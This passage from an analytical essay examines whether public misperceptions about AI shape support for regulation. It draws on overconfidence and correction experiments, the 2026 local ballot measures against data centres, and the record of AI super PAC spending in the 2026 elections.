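*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) extended the research to seven subjects, including nuclear power, vaccines and evolution. Overall, the people who most strongly rejected the scientific consensus again knew the least but rated their own knowledge highest. This overconfidence matters because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to look anything up.

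Neither study shows that ignorance causes opposition, since people who dislike a technology may also avoid learning about it. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) tested whether learning changes attitudes by teaching students the basic science of genetic modification over five weeks. The students became more positive about modified foods and more willing to eat them, so some opposition depends on what people know.

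Facts had less effect on views of nuclear power. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues gave participants information about each energy source's risks, told only some of them the sources' names, and asked them all to choose a mix for 2050. The researchers estimate that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear power than they otherwise would have. Correcting a mistaken accident rate would not remove that dread.

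The comparison with AI has limits. Scientists broadly agree that approved modified foods are safe to eat, so a researcher can reasonably treat strong opposition as a departure from the evidence. Experts on AI disagree about its dangers, so a person who fears it may agree with some of them. Correct answers about AI can also become wrong within months, unlike answers about basic genetics. And about half of US adults use chatbots, which gives them a direct experience of AI that most people don't have with nuclear reactors.

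If Tully and colleagues are right, people who know less about AI may be more accepting of it. The low scorers in their study were more willing to use AI, but they also feared it more and considered it less ethical. A survey about using AI and a survey about regulating it could therefore give opposite impressions of the same people.

### From a belief to a law

Several things must happen before a misperception affects the law. It must change what people want the government to do, and the issue must then matter enough to them to affect their votes. Legislators must notice, and enough of them must agree on a bill. Most research on these steps concerns subjects other than AI.

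Whether correcting a misperception changes people's policy views depends on the policy. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) found that telling Americans the true number of immigrants did little to change their views on immigration. But *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) found that support for raising the US estate tax doubled when people learned how few families pay it. Many people had apparently opposed the tax because they expected it to affect families like their own. A correction can change a view that rests on one mistaken fact, but it has little effect on a view that people hold for several other reasons.

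The next step is salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with everything else. A rule can have 70% support in an opinion poll and still decide almost nobody's vote. Data centres seem to have become salient in 2026. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, wrote that opposition to them had changed the election landscape. But salience is hard to infer from election results. After the 2025 elections, Fortune noted that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

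Legislators respond when they learn what voters think. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) gave a random half of New Mexico's state representatives survey results from their own districts on a spending proposal. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Fake accounts that mislead legislators about public opinion could therefore affect how they vote.

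Researchers disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed earlier studies and found a substantial effect, stronger on salient issues. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence when the preferences of affluent people and interest groups were held constant. AI legislation in Congress gives some support to the second view. According to The Texas Tribune, members had introduced hundreds of AI bills by spring 2026, and none had advanced.

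State officials have moved faster on data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, required data-centre companies to pay for their own infrastructure and paused new grid approvals until an audit. Build American AI, the industry-backed group behind the influencer videos described earlier, then praised Abbott's approach as the right balance. Either public pressure had changed what the industry was asking for, or the group was describing its existing position in friendlier words.

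### The data-centre ballot measures

Ballot measures let voters make policy without going through legislators. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centres by about two to one. In *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) called the vote the first of its kind. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

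*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes the 41 local measures put to voters in ten states on November 3. Ohio had 21 of them. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The data centre industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

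Measures are most likely to appear where opponents are already organised, so the opponents' 40 wins out of 41 don't show that 98% of American communities would vote the same way. But opposition extended beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The reasons voters gave had little to do with what AI can do. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the grid. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution. In Texas, a state sales tax exemption for data centres was also an issue. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for the exemption and quotes an organiser who said rural voters compared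 this with the money missing from their schools.

Voters may still have been wrong about some of these things, but their mistakes would be about bills and water, not AI capability. The industry's advertising on these subjects is also open to dispute. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that groups set up by a data-centre trade association ran ads saying that data centres pay their own energy costs. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, replied that other customers help pay for new power plants and transmission lines. The groups' ads in five states had almost 54 million YouTube views.

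Build American AI announced its own campaign for data centres on August 31, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with about $50 million in the bank. Every measure in Ohio and Wisconsin still went against the industry. It is unclear how much of the money the group had spent by November, or what the margins would have been without the campaign, so the results do not prove that it failed.

Beliefs about capability could have affected the votes indirectly, but opposite beliefs could lead to the same vote. A voter who thinks AI is useless will see no reason to accept a noisy building for it, while one who thinks AI will soon take her job may also vote against the building. Persuading the first voter that AI is powerful might only give her a new reason to oppose the building.

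### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of regulation also spent heavily on candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks are Leading the Future and its rival, the Anthropic-backed Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

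| Race | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
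| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |

The New York figures come from Stan. Most of the others come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. For South Carolina, White gives the lower sum and Stan gives the higher one.

The New York race shows the limits of counting wins. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent money to defeat him. He lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have gained little. Other legislators might still take Bores's defeat as a warning.

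White's headline figure of $250 million combines AI and cryptocurrency spending, and readers could easily mistake it for AI spending alone. White counts $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. In the competitive general-election races White lists, AI-focused groups had spent roughly $7.6 million backing losing candidates and $2.5 million backing winning ones, including spending on the same candidates in primaries. That is a poor record, but it covers only about an eighth of the $79 million.

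Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest went to primaries and safe seats. A group that backs likely winners will win most of its races whether or not its spending affects the results. For example, White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

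Losing does not prove that the money had no effect either, since groups may spend most where their candidate is in trouble, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans in many close races. Experiments are a better way to measure the effect of campaigning. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

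The ads were also unlikely to change what voters believed about AI, because most didn't mention it. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI super PACs in Texas avoided the subject, while polls showed most voters were sceptical of AI. One ad, from a Leading the Future group, called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to investing in technology to defeat China.

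The sponsors may have been aiming at legislators instead. Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about whether this works. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice said politicians may fear angering an industry that spends so much. Brian Roberts, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, said the groups were backing candidates who already agreed with them. If Vandewalker is right, some members of Congress who received no AI money should also become friendlier to the industry, whereas if Roberts is right, the spending should change only who sits in Congress.

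### Does support for regulation depend on misperception?

Some company leaders and officials say exaggerated fear drives demands for AI regulation, while some critics of the industry say its hype frightens politicians into writing rules for AI systems that don't exist. Both views imply that better information about AI would change which policies people want.

The strongest evidence against this is that experts and the public largely agree about regulation. In the 2024 Pew surveys described earlier, 58% of US adults and 56% of AI experts said they were more worried that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The experts knew far more about AI and were far more optimistic about its effects, so if public support for regulation came mainly from ignorance, one would expect a large gap between the two groups.

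People may also want rules for reasons that don't depend on how capable AI is. A writer can object to a company training models on her books without permission, however well the models work. A patient may want a human to be answerable for a diagnosis even if the software is more accurate. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports an extreme form of this kind of objection. Of the 64% of respondents who opposed genetically modified food, 71% said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

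A weakness of the Pew comparison is that its question was broad, so the experts and the public may have given the same answer with different laws in mind. An expert might want independent tests of models' hacking ability, while a member of the public might want to keep chatbots out of schools. Each demand depends on a belief about what AI can do, and either belief could be wrong.

The more specific a rule is, the more it depends on what AI can do. A law that requires a doctor to check every AI diagnosis makes sense if doctors catch the software's errors, but it will harm patients if doctors overrule correct diagnoses more often than they catch wrong ones. A legislator who wrongly believes that AI can't find serious software flaws will see no need for rules about releasing models that can, which would lead to too little regulation in that area. The public has tended to forecast less AI progress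 than experts have, so correcting its forecasts could increase support for some rules.

To find out which demands would change, researchers could follow the estate tax and immigration experiments and show a random half of participants current test results for a named AI system. They could then ask all participants whether they support each of a dozen specific rules, and why. Learning that the software was accurate might reduce support for human checks on AI diagnoses, but it probably would not reduce support for requiring consent before training on copyrighted books, or opposition to a data centre next door.
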